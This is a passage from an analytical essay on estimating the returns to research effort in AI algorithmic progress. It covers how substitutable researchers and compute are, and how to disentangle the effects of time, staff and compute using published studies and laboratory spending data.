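Ho and Whitfill give estimates for both language models and computer vision. Tadepalli lists these with a computer-vision estimate from Davidson and Houlden (2025) and a broad range of 1 to 4 from Eth and Davidson (2025). Eth and Davidson got their range by dividing rates of progress in several fields by the growth of their inputs.

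Tadepalli's own estimate, from October 2026, uses the staff of frontier laboratories. He wants to know how many AI researchers a given stock of chips could run, so the efficiency he cares most about is that of running a finished model. For this he uses the falling price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That gives 1.17 log points a year, or 3.2x. Because this figure comes from a few freely available models over a short period, he gives it half the weight and divides the rest equally among three estimates based on training compute:

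- 0.99 for language models
- 0.92 for computer vision
- 0.09 for the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale of training

The weighted average is 0.92. Staff grew 0.86 log points a year, so r is 1.07.

| Field | Measure of effort | r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
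| Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Mostly language models | Frontier laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
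| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |

Most of the central values lie between 0.8 and 2, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because some of the estimates share data. Erdil and colleagues and Tadepalli use the same nine-month halving time for computer vision. Most of the ranges also include 1, so we can't tell from these studies whether efficiency grew faster or slower than effort. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions that are "shakier than most people realize".

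### Larger teams and longer reference lists

Another test of whether ideas are getting harder to find doesn't require measuring progress. As a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. If it is rising, we would expect researchers to specialise more, work in larger teams and cite more earlier work.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* applies two of these tests, the average number of authors and the number of citations per paper, to academic papers on AI. It concludes that there is decent evidence of a rising burden of knowledge in the field.

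This evidence is suggestive but indirect. AI papers might have more authors because large experiments need more engineers, or because laboratories now list contributors as authors more readily. Reference lists might be longer because reviewers expect it, or because there are more papers to cite. Neither trend can give a value for r. A rising burden of knowledge would lower each researcher's output, but as the post notes, the field's total output could keep growing if enough new people and money came in.

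### What to divide by

The hardest part of estimating r for AI is choosing the denominator, the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli gives three options. Staff at the frontier laboratories grew 0.86 log points a year. Staff and experiment compute together, weighted by their shares of research spending, grew about 1.15 log points a year. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. The table shows three of his efficiency growth rates divided by each of these.

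| Efficiency growth, log points a year | Frontier staff (0.86) | Staff and compute (1.15) | Sector-wide staff (0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (training gains at every scale) | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 0.92 (weighted average) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 1.17 (running costs) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.6 |

In the middle row, the same record of progress gives an r of 0.8, 1.1 or 4.4. Ten times the effort would make algorithms about 6 times as efficient if r is 0.8, 12 times if it is 1.1 and 25,000 times if it is 4.4. If we used Davidson's estimate that the field grows 11% a year, r would be about 9.

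Tadepalli calculates that the rate of efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty about whether r is high enough for AI research to speed itself up. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing the growth of effort exactly would remove 11%. But he assumes that effort grows by 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year, a range that excludes the sector-wide figure. His ranking therefore holds only if the staff of the frontier laboratories are roughly the right people to count.

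The laboratories also build on outside research, so the right growth rate for effort may lie between their own and the sector's. If half of the useful research came from the laboratories, where effort grew 0.86 log points a year, and half from the wider sector, where it grew 0.21, the combined growth rate would be about 0.54 and r would be 1.7.

Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow counts tend to grow faster because they start from a smaller base. If the laboratories kept growing four times as fast as the sector, they would eventually employ everyone in it, and the two growth rates would have to converge. An r based on laboratory staff therefore reflects an unusual period of expansion and may underestimate the long-run value.

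Tadepalli's staffing and progress figures also cover different periods, as he acknowledges. He measures staff growth since late 2022, but his three training estimates cover roughly the decade from 2012, and his running-cost estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. If the frontier laboratories hired more slowly before ChatGPT, dividing a decade of progress by their recent staff growth makes r too low for that decade. The computer-vision estimates by Erdil and colleagues avoid this problem because they use author counts and progress from the same ten years.

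The rate of 0.09 in the numerator excludes the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers. The full 76-fold gain in small training runs is 0.39 log points a year over eleven years, which would give an r of about 0.5 with frontier staff and 1.9 with sector-wide staff. If growing compute produced much of the remaining gain in efficiency, the higher values of r overstate what researchers contributed.

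Adding experiment compute to the denominator lowers r from 1.1 to 0.8, for a similar reason. When only the laboratories' staff are counted, all the progress they made with rapidly growing amounts of compute is attributed to them. The lower figure counts staff and compute together, so it is a weaker guide to what another researcher would add on their own.

### What r means for the two readings of "proportionate"

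On the headcount reading, yearly progress is proportional to the number of researchers. That would make β zero and r infinite, so every finite estimate of r contradicts it. OpenAI's staff, for example, grew about 2.3x a year between 2022 and 2025, or roughly 12-fold in three years. If yearly progress had risen in proportion, efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year (about 2.5x) would have become 11 log points a year. Algorithms would then become more than 50,000 times as efficient every year, which is far faster than anything that has happened.

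Staff moving to other work, such as sales, could explain only a small part of this gap. Output per person would have stayed constant only if the share of OpenAI's staff working on efficiency had fallen by about 92%.

The sector-wide count leads to the same conclusion. At 23% a year, staff would grow about eightfold in a decade. The fastest estimate of recent algorithmic progress is 10x a year, or about 2.3 in natural log terms, which is two and a half times 0.92.

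The case that progress grew in proportion to the number of researchers is stronger if progress is measured in absolute gains instead of percentages. An OECD book on research productivity describes the same disagreement about crop yields. In its example, constant research effort added the same amount to yields each year, so the percentage growth rate slowed from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would call this evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, while their critics would say research is as productive as ever.

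If λ and β are both 1 in the law of motion, r is 1 and the equation becomes dA/dt = δ · R, so each researcher adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year. An r close to 1 therefore means that progress in units of efficiency was proportional to headcount, even though percentage growth was far from it.

For AI, it is usually more useful to measure progress in percentages than in absolute terms. Going from 100 to 200 units of efficiency raises a score such as the ECI by about as much as going from 1 to 2, although the absolute increase is a hundred times as large.

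The doubling reading, in which r is the size of the gain from each doubling of effort, fits the record much better. When effort is measured by frontier staff, with or without their compute, efficiency doubled about once for each doubling of effort, which is close to proportionate. When effort is measured by sector-wide staff, efficiency grew much more than proportionately. But most of these estimates assume, rather than test, that each doubling of effort brings the same gain. Only the chess study had enough data to test the law of motion in any detail, and it found an r below 1.

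Even if r is high, a steady pace of progress takes more and more people. The record ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, while staff at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown roughly 2x a year or more. If staff doubles every year and the score keeps rising at the same rate, each point takes twice as many researcher-years as the year before.

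## Could more researchers have sped up progress without more compute?

More researchers would probably have sped up progress, but less than proportionally. Most estimates imply that doubling the field's researchers with the same chips would have raised research output by between 20% and 75%, though a result in one analysis implies almost no increase. Researchers and compute have grown together since 2012, so nobody has observed the effect of adding researchers alone, and every estimate relies on a formula for how the two combine.

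### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers and 100 units of chips for experiments produces 100 units of research a year. It then hires another 100 researchers but buys no more chips.

Suppose the number of researchers doubles while the number of chips stays the same, and output was 100 before. If researchers and chips are perfect substitutes, either can do the other's work. The new researchers might work out on paper which ideas will fail, or design one careful experiment instead of ten crude ones. If each input supplied half the output before, output rises to 150. If the two are perfect complements, every idea needs a test of a fixed size. Because the chips were already busy, the new ideas have to wait and output stays at 100. It would reach 200 only if the chips doubled too.

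Most real cases lie in between. Economists cover them all with one formula:

F = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research output, K is compute, L is researchers and γ is the weight on compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), describes how easily one input replaces the other. Above 1 they are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. With γ at one half, the laboratory's output would be:

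| How the inputs combine | σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either replaces the other fully | infinite | 150 | 550 | 5,050 |
| In between | 1 | 141 | 316 | 1,000 |
| Each partly needs the other | 0.5 | 133 | 182 | 198 |
| Each is useless without more of the other | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Doubling the staff gives similar results in the first three rows, but growth like OpenAI's, roughly 12-fold in three years, would give very different ones. When σ is below 1, hiring alone can't get the laboratory past a ceiling, which is 200 in the third row.

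The last row also shows that losing researchers can have a very different effect from gaining them. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. That is plausible, but it would be true even if researchers and compute were perfect complements, in which case a laboratory that lost 90% of its staff would lose 90% of its output, while one that increased its staff tenfold would gain nothing.

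### A formula that is four-fifths people

Douglas and Verstyuk use the in-between case, where σ is 1, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research and A is a productivity constant. K is each year's US investment in computers multiplied by the computing speed a dollar bought that year, added up over the years, minus depreciation. L is the number of computer systems analysts and computer scientists working in the US.

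They took the exponents from the US scientific research industry instead of fitting them to data on AI. Payroll made up about 80% of the value that the industry added in 2017, so they gave labour 0.8 and compute the remaining 0.2. (In the US economy as a whole, the share that doesn't go to payroll is about 0.45.) They fitted only A, separately for each measure of output, and changing A moves a curve up or down without changing its slope.

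Under this formula, doubling the number of researchers while compute stays fixed multiplies output by 1.74. Doubling compute while the number of researchers stays fixed multiplies output by only 1.15, and it would take 16 times the compute to match the gain from doubling the researchers. Yet Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that Moore's law has been the main driver of AI progress, because compute grew so much faster than the workforce. If compute doubles every two years and has an exponent of 0.2, it doubles output every ten years. AI papers and patents did double about every ten years, and this is how Douglas and Verstyuk explain why they took five times as long to double as compute.

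But the formula gives a doubling time of exactly ten years only if the number of researchers never grows. If it grew by just 3% a year, the formula would predict a doubling about every seven and a half years. The paper's own count of computer scientists grew faster than the US workforce as a whole, though much more slowly after 2000. Papers and patents mostly lie above the formula's predictions in the early decades and below them in the last one, as they would if the formula predicted growth that was too fast.

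To measure progress in performance, Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 benchmarks, each a combination of a task and a dataset, in a public database of machine-learning results. The index rises when a new system beats an old record. It gives more weight to benchmarks with many entries, though only 1,106 have ten or more. Because it also rises faster when systems beat records on more benchmarks at once, having more people submit results can raise the index even if the typical improvement stays the same size.

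The formula explains 93% of the variation in patents and 88% in papers. It explains less of the variation in performance: 79% for chess ratings, 73% for the index and 66% for image recognition on ImageNet. These are fairly good fits for a formula with one adjustable number, but nearly all the series rise steadily, so many other things that grew over the same decades could fit them too.

Douglas and Verstyuk also note that the "AI winters" of 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000 do not stand out as exceptions. This is weak evidence that cuts in AI funding did little harm while computers kept improving. They have only one data point per decade before 2000, and their formula's inputs, all US computing (K) and all computer scientists (L), don't fall when a government stops paying for AI.

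### Testing the fixed shares

Using these broad totals is harmless only if AI's share of computing, and of computer scientists, stayed constant. Douglas and Verstyuk doubt that its share of computing was constant, because NVIDIA's revenue rose sixfold relative to US investment in computers between 2010 and 2022.

A sixfold rise in AI's share, spread over twelve years and raised to the power of 0.2, would shorten the doubling time predicted by their formula only from ten years to about seven. But the index and the other performance benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years.

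A bigger correction does fit the benchmarks better. If the compute used for AI research had doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022, as the training compute of milestone systems did, the formula would predict that output doubled every two and a half years. Douglas and Verstyuk accept that this would be closer to their benchmark index, but papers kept doubling every ten years, so no single growth rate of compute fits both kinds of output. Training compute may also be a poor stand-in for research compute, since a field can put a growing share of its chips into its largest run.

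An error in the growth of the AI workforce distorts the prediction four times as much as an equal error in the growth of compute, because the exponent on labour is four times as large. If the share of computer scientists who work on AI had grown by 10% a year after 2012, predicted output would have grown nearly 8 percentage points a year faster. That share may well have grown quickly, but the occupation data don't measure it.

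Counting papers as output also weakens the claim about researchers. Writing a paper takes a certain amount of someone's time, so the number of papers will follow the number of people fairly closely whether or not AI systems improve. A formula that gives labour four-fifths of the weight would then fit well, but that fit would be little evidence that extra researchers made AI better. The performance benchmarks avoid this problem, but the formula needs faster growth in compute to fit them.

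### Is deep learning different from other research?

The 80% payroll share comes from an industry that includes biology, chemistry and many other fields. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) instead estimated the weights from deep-learning experiments. They collected 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 on two computer-vision tasks, recognising what a photograph shows and finding the objects in it. For each model, they recorded how much compute it used and how much it improved on the systems it was compared with.

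They also needed a measure of each team's researchers. Counting authors would give a student the same weight as a leading researcher, so they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning publications to compress the authors' track records into one number for each team. That number predicted later citations and the standing of the journal or conference four to five times as well as simpler measures, such as the authors' earlier citations.

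Across both tasks, doubling a team's "human capital" with the same compute was associated with an improvement about 21% larger. Doubling compute with the same team was associated with one about 11% larger, and doubling both with one about 34% larger. Human capital measured this way has no natural unit, so the 21% is not the effect of doubling headcount. The figures are also correlations. If laboratories give their best teams the most chips, or give their most promising projects both the best teams and the most chips, the estimates will mix up the effects of the team, the compute and the project.

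From the two exponents, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an organisation spending its money well would put 29% to 44% of its research budget into compute. The comparable share in US science and engineering is generally below 20%. It is about 6% across university science and engineering, and reaches 15% in physics. They describe deep-learning research as roughly five times as capital-intensive as other US research in these fields, though it is only two to three times as capital-intensive as physics.

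If compute has 37% of the weight instead of 20%, doubling the researchers without adding compute would raise output somewhat less, multiplying it by about 1.55 instead of 1.74.

Both figures assume that σ is 1. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates clustered tightly around 1, slightly above it for the task with the most data. But their approximation is accurate only when σ is already close to 1, so the test is better at confirming the assumption than at detecting strong complements. Computer vision also had plenty of labelled images, and extra compute would probably have helped less in a field short of data.

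### The same laboratories, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations in total from 2014 to 2024.

Their method uses the large fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' pay over this period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, a laboratory should buy much more compute per employee as the relative price falls, but if they are complements, it should change the mix very little. The elasticity σ is the percentage change in compute per employee for each 1% change in the relative price. Whitfill and Wu compared each laboratory with itself over time so that lasting differences between companies would not affect the result.

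The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second estimate replaced raw compute with a measure based on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so experiments must grow as the models do. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make compute and researchers perfect complements.

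The same record can support both answers. Suppose pay at a laboratory stays the same, the price of a unit of compute halves, and the largest training run grows from 1 unit to 10. The laboratory used to give each researcher 1 unit for experiments and now gives each 10.

Measured in raw compute, the price halved and the laboratory bought ten times as much per researcher, which implies a σ of about 3.3. Measured in experiments at the size of the largest model, the price rose fivefold, because each experiment now takes ten times the compute at half the price. The laboratory still bought one experiment per researcher, which implies a σ of zero.

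The disagreement therefore depends on whether tests on small models reliably predict what will happen in large ones. If they do, raw compute is the right measure, and clever researchers can make a lot of progress with a fixed stock of chips. If they don't, researchers need ever larger experiments to keep up the same pace. The mistaken Kaplan rule came from small tests that misled a capable team. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that more research might improve the extrapolation. They consider the evidence mixed.

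The data can't show which of the two is right, mainly because laboratories do not publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same in every case, and they concede that the estimate based on experiments "could be badly wrong" as a result. Research compute drops out of that version's calculation of σ, which then depends only on how headcount changed with relative pay after accounting for training compute.

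Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute weakens the other estimate too. Laboratories built much larger models after 2014 partly because they had found that larger models worked better. Under this assumption, that whole expansion looks like a response to cheaper chips, so the estimate of σ is too high.

The estimate of 2.58 is fragile, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be 1. It fell to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of compute, and a value below 1 implies that researchers and compute are complements. The estimate based on experiments stayed near or below zero in every check, though this stability may be partly due to the fixed ratio.

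Adding the size of the training run to the calculation made σ fall sharply. This favours the experiments version, because σ should have stayed roughly the same if raw compute were the right measure. But it is only weak evidence, since there are just 27 observations and nearly everything in them rises together. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The same uncertainty affects some estimates of the returns to research effort. Tadepalli, for example, grants that experiment compute could be a strong complement to researchers, but leaves that limit out of his model.

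### Where the laboratories put their money

AI laboratories' budgets show what their leaders think they need. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went to final training runs. The largest of those runs produced GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI assumed that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

The 5 billion dollar figure is partly a guess. It comes from documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. They listed 3 billion dollars for training and 1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that meant two years, so it doubled the research figure.

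Some independent support comes from the accounts that two Chinese companies had to publish when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 22.6% of that spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they could copy what already worked. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

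A laboratory uses most of its compute for work other than building its product. Some of that compute generates training data or trains models that are never released, but much of it goes to testing ideas. If companies could save money by having researchers think more and run fewer experiments, they would presumably do so. Epoch AI also doubts that a company with a tenth of its competitors' compute can make up the difference by borrowing their ideas.

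The accounts of the Chinese companies also show that they spent more on compute than on staff. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent 142 million dollars on research and development compute and 48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent 183 million on compute and 72 million on staff in the first half of the year. Without the final training runs, compute was about 70% of combined spending on compute and staff at both companies. Anthropic spent 4.1 billion dollars on such compute in 2025 and 2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from serving its customers. Even if all of the 2.9 billion had been researchers' pay, compute would have made up 59% of the total.

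If budget shares are good weights, as they are when a laboratory spends its money well and σ is 1, the three sources give quite different answers about hiring:

| Source of the weight | Weight on compute | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research industry, Douglas and Verstyuk | 0.20 | 1.74x | 6.3x | 1.15x |
| Computer-vision models, Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.37 | 1.55x | 4.3x | 1.29x |
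| MiniMax and Z.ai accounts, Epoch AI | 0.70 | 1.23x | 2.0x | 1.62x |

The last row may overstate how much extra researchers would help, because the companies' staff costs include people who do no research. If researchers received only half of the pay, the weight on compute would be about 0.82, and doubling the number of researchers would give a speedup of only 1.13x. The companies' accounts are the most relevant evidence for a leading laboratory today, but they are a worse guide to 2012, when AlexNet needed two graphics cards and a year of Krizhevsky's time. Extra people probably made more difference then than they would now.

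Compute's share of the budget has probably risen a great deal since then, and may still be rising. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its budget for 2025. We can't infer σ from this trend. Compute's share would rise if compute and researchers were substitutes, because chips became cheaper and laboratories shifted towards them, but it would also rise if they were complements, because frontier-sized experiments became more expensive and laboratories had to pay for them.

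### Researchers with few chips

University researchers are the closest example of a surge of people without compute. US universities spend a little over 2 billion dollars a year on research equipment and software across all subjects, about 4% of their research spending, according to figures that Besiroglu and colleagues cite. OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 cost more than twice as much. Universities can also rent chips or use national computing centres, so the real gap is smaller than this comparison implies, but it is still clearly large.

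Suppose a university AI group spends 6% of its budget on compute, the average share for equipment in science and engineering, and that the right weight on compute is 0.37. Then an extra dollar spent on chips would produce about nine times as much research as an extra dollar spent on salaries. With the best mix, the group could produce about 50% more for the same money with a third fewer people. Universities also exist to train students, so this doesn't justify firing anyone. But it suggests that hiring more academics without giving them chips was an expensive way to speed up progress, at least on problems where experiments matter as much as they did in computer vision.

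Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experiment compute, which would be expensive, or using AI systems in place of the extra staff. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. But in the example at the start of this section, doubling the researchers gave 150 with perfect substitutes and 133 with moderate complements, and few managers could guess precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate them more clearly, since the answers there were 550 and 182.

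## Can years, researchers and compute be told apart when all three grew together?

We can't separate the effects of years, research effort and compute using the overall record since 2012, because all three rose smoothly for most of the period. A forecaster can credit any one of them with all the progress and fit the data equally well. Comparisons within AI help a little, since some isolate the effect of compute fairly cleanly, but none does the same for researchers.

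### Three explanations for one straight line

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency, A, grows at a constant rate g, so that its logarithm rises in a straight line with time t:

ln A = a + g · t

If only calendar time matters, that is the whole explanation. If research effort matters instead, efficiency depends on cumulative effort, E, through the returns to research effort, r:

ln A = b + r · ln E

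But if E also grows at a constant rate n, then ln E = ln E₀ + n · t, where E₀ is the effort at the start. Substituting this gives

ln A = (b + r · ln E₀) + r · n · t

This is again a straight line in time, with slope r · n. The effort explanation fits any observed slope g exactly if r = g/n. The same goes for compute. If efficiency rises by k for each unit of log compute, and log compute rises by m a year, the slope is k · m. A mixture of all three has a slope of g₀ + r · n + k · m, where g₀ is the part due to time alone. The single observed slope can't determine the three unknowns g₀, r and k.

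For example, suppose a field's efficiency doubles every year, its cumulative researcher-years double every two years and its compute doubles every six months. Each row below gives an explanation that fits this history perfectly, then the number of efficiency doublings per year it predicts if one input changes pace.

| Explanation | History so far | Effort grows twice as fast | Compute grows half as fast |
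|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling per year, whatever happens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two doublings per doubling of effort | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Half a doubling per doubling of compute | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A mixture (0.4 from time, 0.3 from effort, 0.3 from compute) | 1 | 1.3 | 0.85 |

More years of the same history would not help, because years, researchers and compute would still be growing together. Their effects can be told apart only when one input's growth rate changes and the others' rates don't.

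Economists know this problem from manufacturing. Wright's law holds that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The generalised form of Moore's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) credits Sahal (1979) with first pointing out that if production grows exponentially and costs fall exponentially, Wright's law follows automatically. The two laws can be told apart only if production growth fluctuates a lot, which it rarely does.

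Adding up past effort also smooths out the fluctuations that do occur. If a field's headcount has long grown 10% a year and is then twice its trend for one year, cumulative effort ends that year only 9% above its trend. With an r of 1, efficiency would also be 9% higher, a difference too small for any measure of AI progress to detect.

### What the Second World War separated

Some industries have had the sudden changes needed to tell such factors apart. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied American military production in the Second World War, when output soared and then collapsed. They collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, and data on the fall in unit cost of more than 500 products. Ford's M-20 armoured car was typical. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 cars a month by September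 and had dropped steeply by the following spring.

The hours needed to build each M-20 kept falling after production dropped. That alone fits both explanations, since time kept passing and the total number of cars built kept rising, but the rate of the fall can help separate them. Costs should fall steadily if only time matters, but if experience matters, they should fall quickly while output is high compared with past output and slowly afterwards. Across their data, Lafond and colleagues found that experience and a time trend each explained roughly half of the average fall in costs, though the split varied a lot between products. An earlier study of a Boeing bomber plant, which they cite, found that productivity stopped growing when production was scaled down.

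The military's orders depended on the needs of the battlefield and hardly at all on the price of an armoured car, so falling costs did not cause the rise in production. AI has had no episode like this. The AI winters come closest, but records from those years are too sparse to use.

The half that Lafond and colleagues credit to time includes the effect of anything that improved steadily outside the product being studied, such as machine tools, so it doesn't mean that the passing of years lowers costs by itself. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) makes the same point about Moore's law, whose time trend includes advances in science and ideas borrowed from other technologies. It also cites a 2016 study by Magee and co-authors, which found steady improvement even in technologies whose patents did not grow exponentially. This is decent evidence that steady progress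 doesn't always need growing effort within the field. But a field can benefit from growing effort elsewhere, as language modeling did when it adopted residual connections from computer vision.

### Did progress bring in the money?

Efficiency and research effort would grow at the same rate even if researchers contributed nothing, provided that efficiency doubled every year on its own and investors responded to each doubling by doubling what they spent on research. Dividing one growth rate by the other would then give an r of 1, close to Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for frontier laboratories. So we would expect an r of about 1 whether effort drove progress with moderate returns or progress drove effort and effort had no effect.

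Progress probably does attract effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of AI development, more capable systems bring in money that pays for more chips. Lafond and colleagues cite a simulation of the equivalent problem in manufacturing. Costs in the simulation fell only with time, but lower prices increased sales, so the standard method wrongly found that production experience had reduced costs.

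One way to test whether more people and compute caused progress or followed it is to see which came first. Speech recognition improved sharply in 2011 and image recognition in 2012, while attendance at NeurIPS took off only from 2013, so the successes seem to have come before the surge in people. Training compute began growing faster around 2010, before either success, so the speedup can't have been a response to them, although the 2010 date is approximate.

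This test becomes less reliable in later years. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories pay for most of their work with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect AI to do. If investors correctly foresee an improvement, their money arrives first, and effort appears to cause progress that would have happened anyway.

People also joined deep learning after 2012 because it had just begun to work. Such a method may have many easy gains left, which would make the newcomers look more productive than they were. ImageNet results allow a rough check. In 2012, before the surge, AlexNet's team of three made 36% fewer errors than the previous winner. The winners of the next three contests cut errors by 29%, 43% and 47%, an average of 40%, with far more teams competing. The yearly gain was therefore hardly larger after the surge. This counts against the view that added researchers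 sped up progress, but it is weak evidence that they made no difference. AlexNet drew on decades of ideas that nobody had yet tried at that scale, which could be done only once, so progress might have slowed without new people.

### Delays, and staff who build products

Research can take years to pay off. New staff have to learn the field, and other laboratories have to read about a result before they can build on it. If effort acts after a delay of d years, the equation becomes

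ln A = (b + r · ln E₀ − r · n · d) + r · n · t

When growth is steady, the delay lowers the line without changing its slope, so we can't tell from the line how long the delay is. The delay matters when growth changes. If it is two years, a hiring boom that starts in 2022 should speed up progress in 2024, and comparing 2021 with 2023 would wrongly show no effect.

Little is known about how long the delay is for AI. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, which sets a minimum delay for ideas that need a new model. They found no direct evidence on how much such slow steps hold back progress. Forecasters who can choose any delay from three months to several years can match many speed-ups in progress with some earlier rise in effort, so they have to fix the delay before they look at the results.

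The shift from research to products has a more predictable effect. Headcount overstates the growth of research effort if a growing share of staff sell or maintain products. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's vacancies, total staff grew 2.3x a year and non-sales staff grew 1.9x. With efficiency growing 0.92 log points a year, the first figure gives an r of 1.1 and the second gives 1.4. Correcting for the shift therefore makes researchers look more productive, but it can't show whether they caused the progress. Better data would settle the size of the correction, and Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority and type of work.

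### Fields with smaller inflows

If effort drives progress, fields that attracted fewer newcomers should have improved more slowly. Tests on Stockfish, the chess program, grew about a third as fast as the number of authors in computer vision, and its efficiency improved a bit more than half as fast as computer vision's. The two would have improved at the same rate if only time mattered, whereas Stockfish would have improved a third as fast if progress depended only on effort, with equal returns in both fields. The actual rate is in between, as we would expect if both time and effort mattered. I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison, though, because it covers only two fields and measures effort in tests for one and authors for the other.

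The crop data fit the calendar-time view better, because cotton and wheat yields kept growing even when research on them stayed roughly constant.

Comparing r across AI fields offers another check, because if every field improved at the same pace whatever its effort, r would be highest where effort grew slowest. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Such similar values would fit a common return to effort, but the ranges overlap so widely that the true values could be very different. Each field also supplies only one data point, because the paper's authors, Ho and Whitfill, assume a constant rate of progress within each field.

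Selection affects all these comparisons. Researchers went into computer vision because it looked promising, and a field that draws a large inflow for that reason would probably have done better than average even without it.

### Small models against large ones

The cleanest comparisons are between models built at about the same time with different amounts of compute. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion adjustable numbers. Because one company built them all so close together, neither the passage of time nor the growth of the field can explain much of the difference between them. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used these models to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with compute. He then applied the estimate to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model whose main training run used about ten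 times the compute of GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 scored as well as predicted or better.

This is strong evidence that compute improves a model when the recipe stays the same. But it can't show where the recipe came from, so the extra researchers could still have been essential to every model in the series.

The opposite comparison holds compute fixed and varies the date. Years and researchers both accumulate, so it measures their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues made this comparison with small training runs, and their result suggests that a decade of extra people and time achieved much less where compute stayed small.

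Small models in everyday use seem to have done better than small training runs. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If that gap has stayed about the same, these models have improved about as fast as the largest ones. But a consumer card limits only the compute needed to run a model. The developer may have trained the model with far more compute than earlier models of the same size, or on text that a larger model wrote. The progress of these models therefore doesn't contradict the results from small training runs.

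### Laboratories with different mixes

One could compare laboratories that hire many people per chip with laboratories that hire few. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argued that the ratio of researchers to compute has varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit on progress. The post's author found this a persuasive argument against a simple model in which researchers and raw compute are strong complements. The argument is less persuasive if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, because the number of such experiments per researcher has varied much less.

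Comparing the leading American laboratories doesn't help much in separating the effects of researchers and compute. Anthropic has increased both its staff and its spending on compute faster than OpenAI has, so if Anthropic improved faster, either could explain it.

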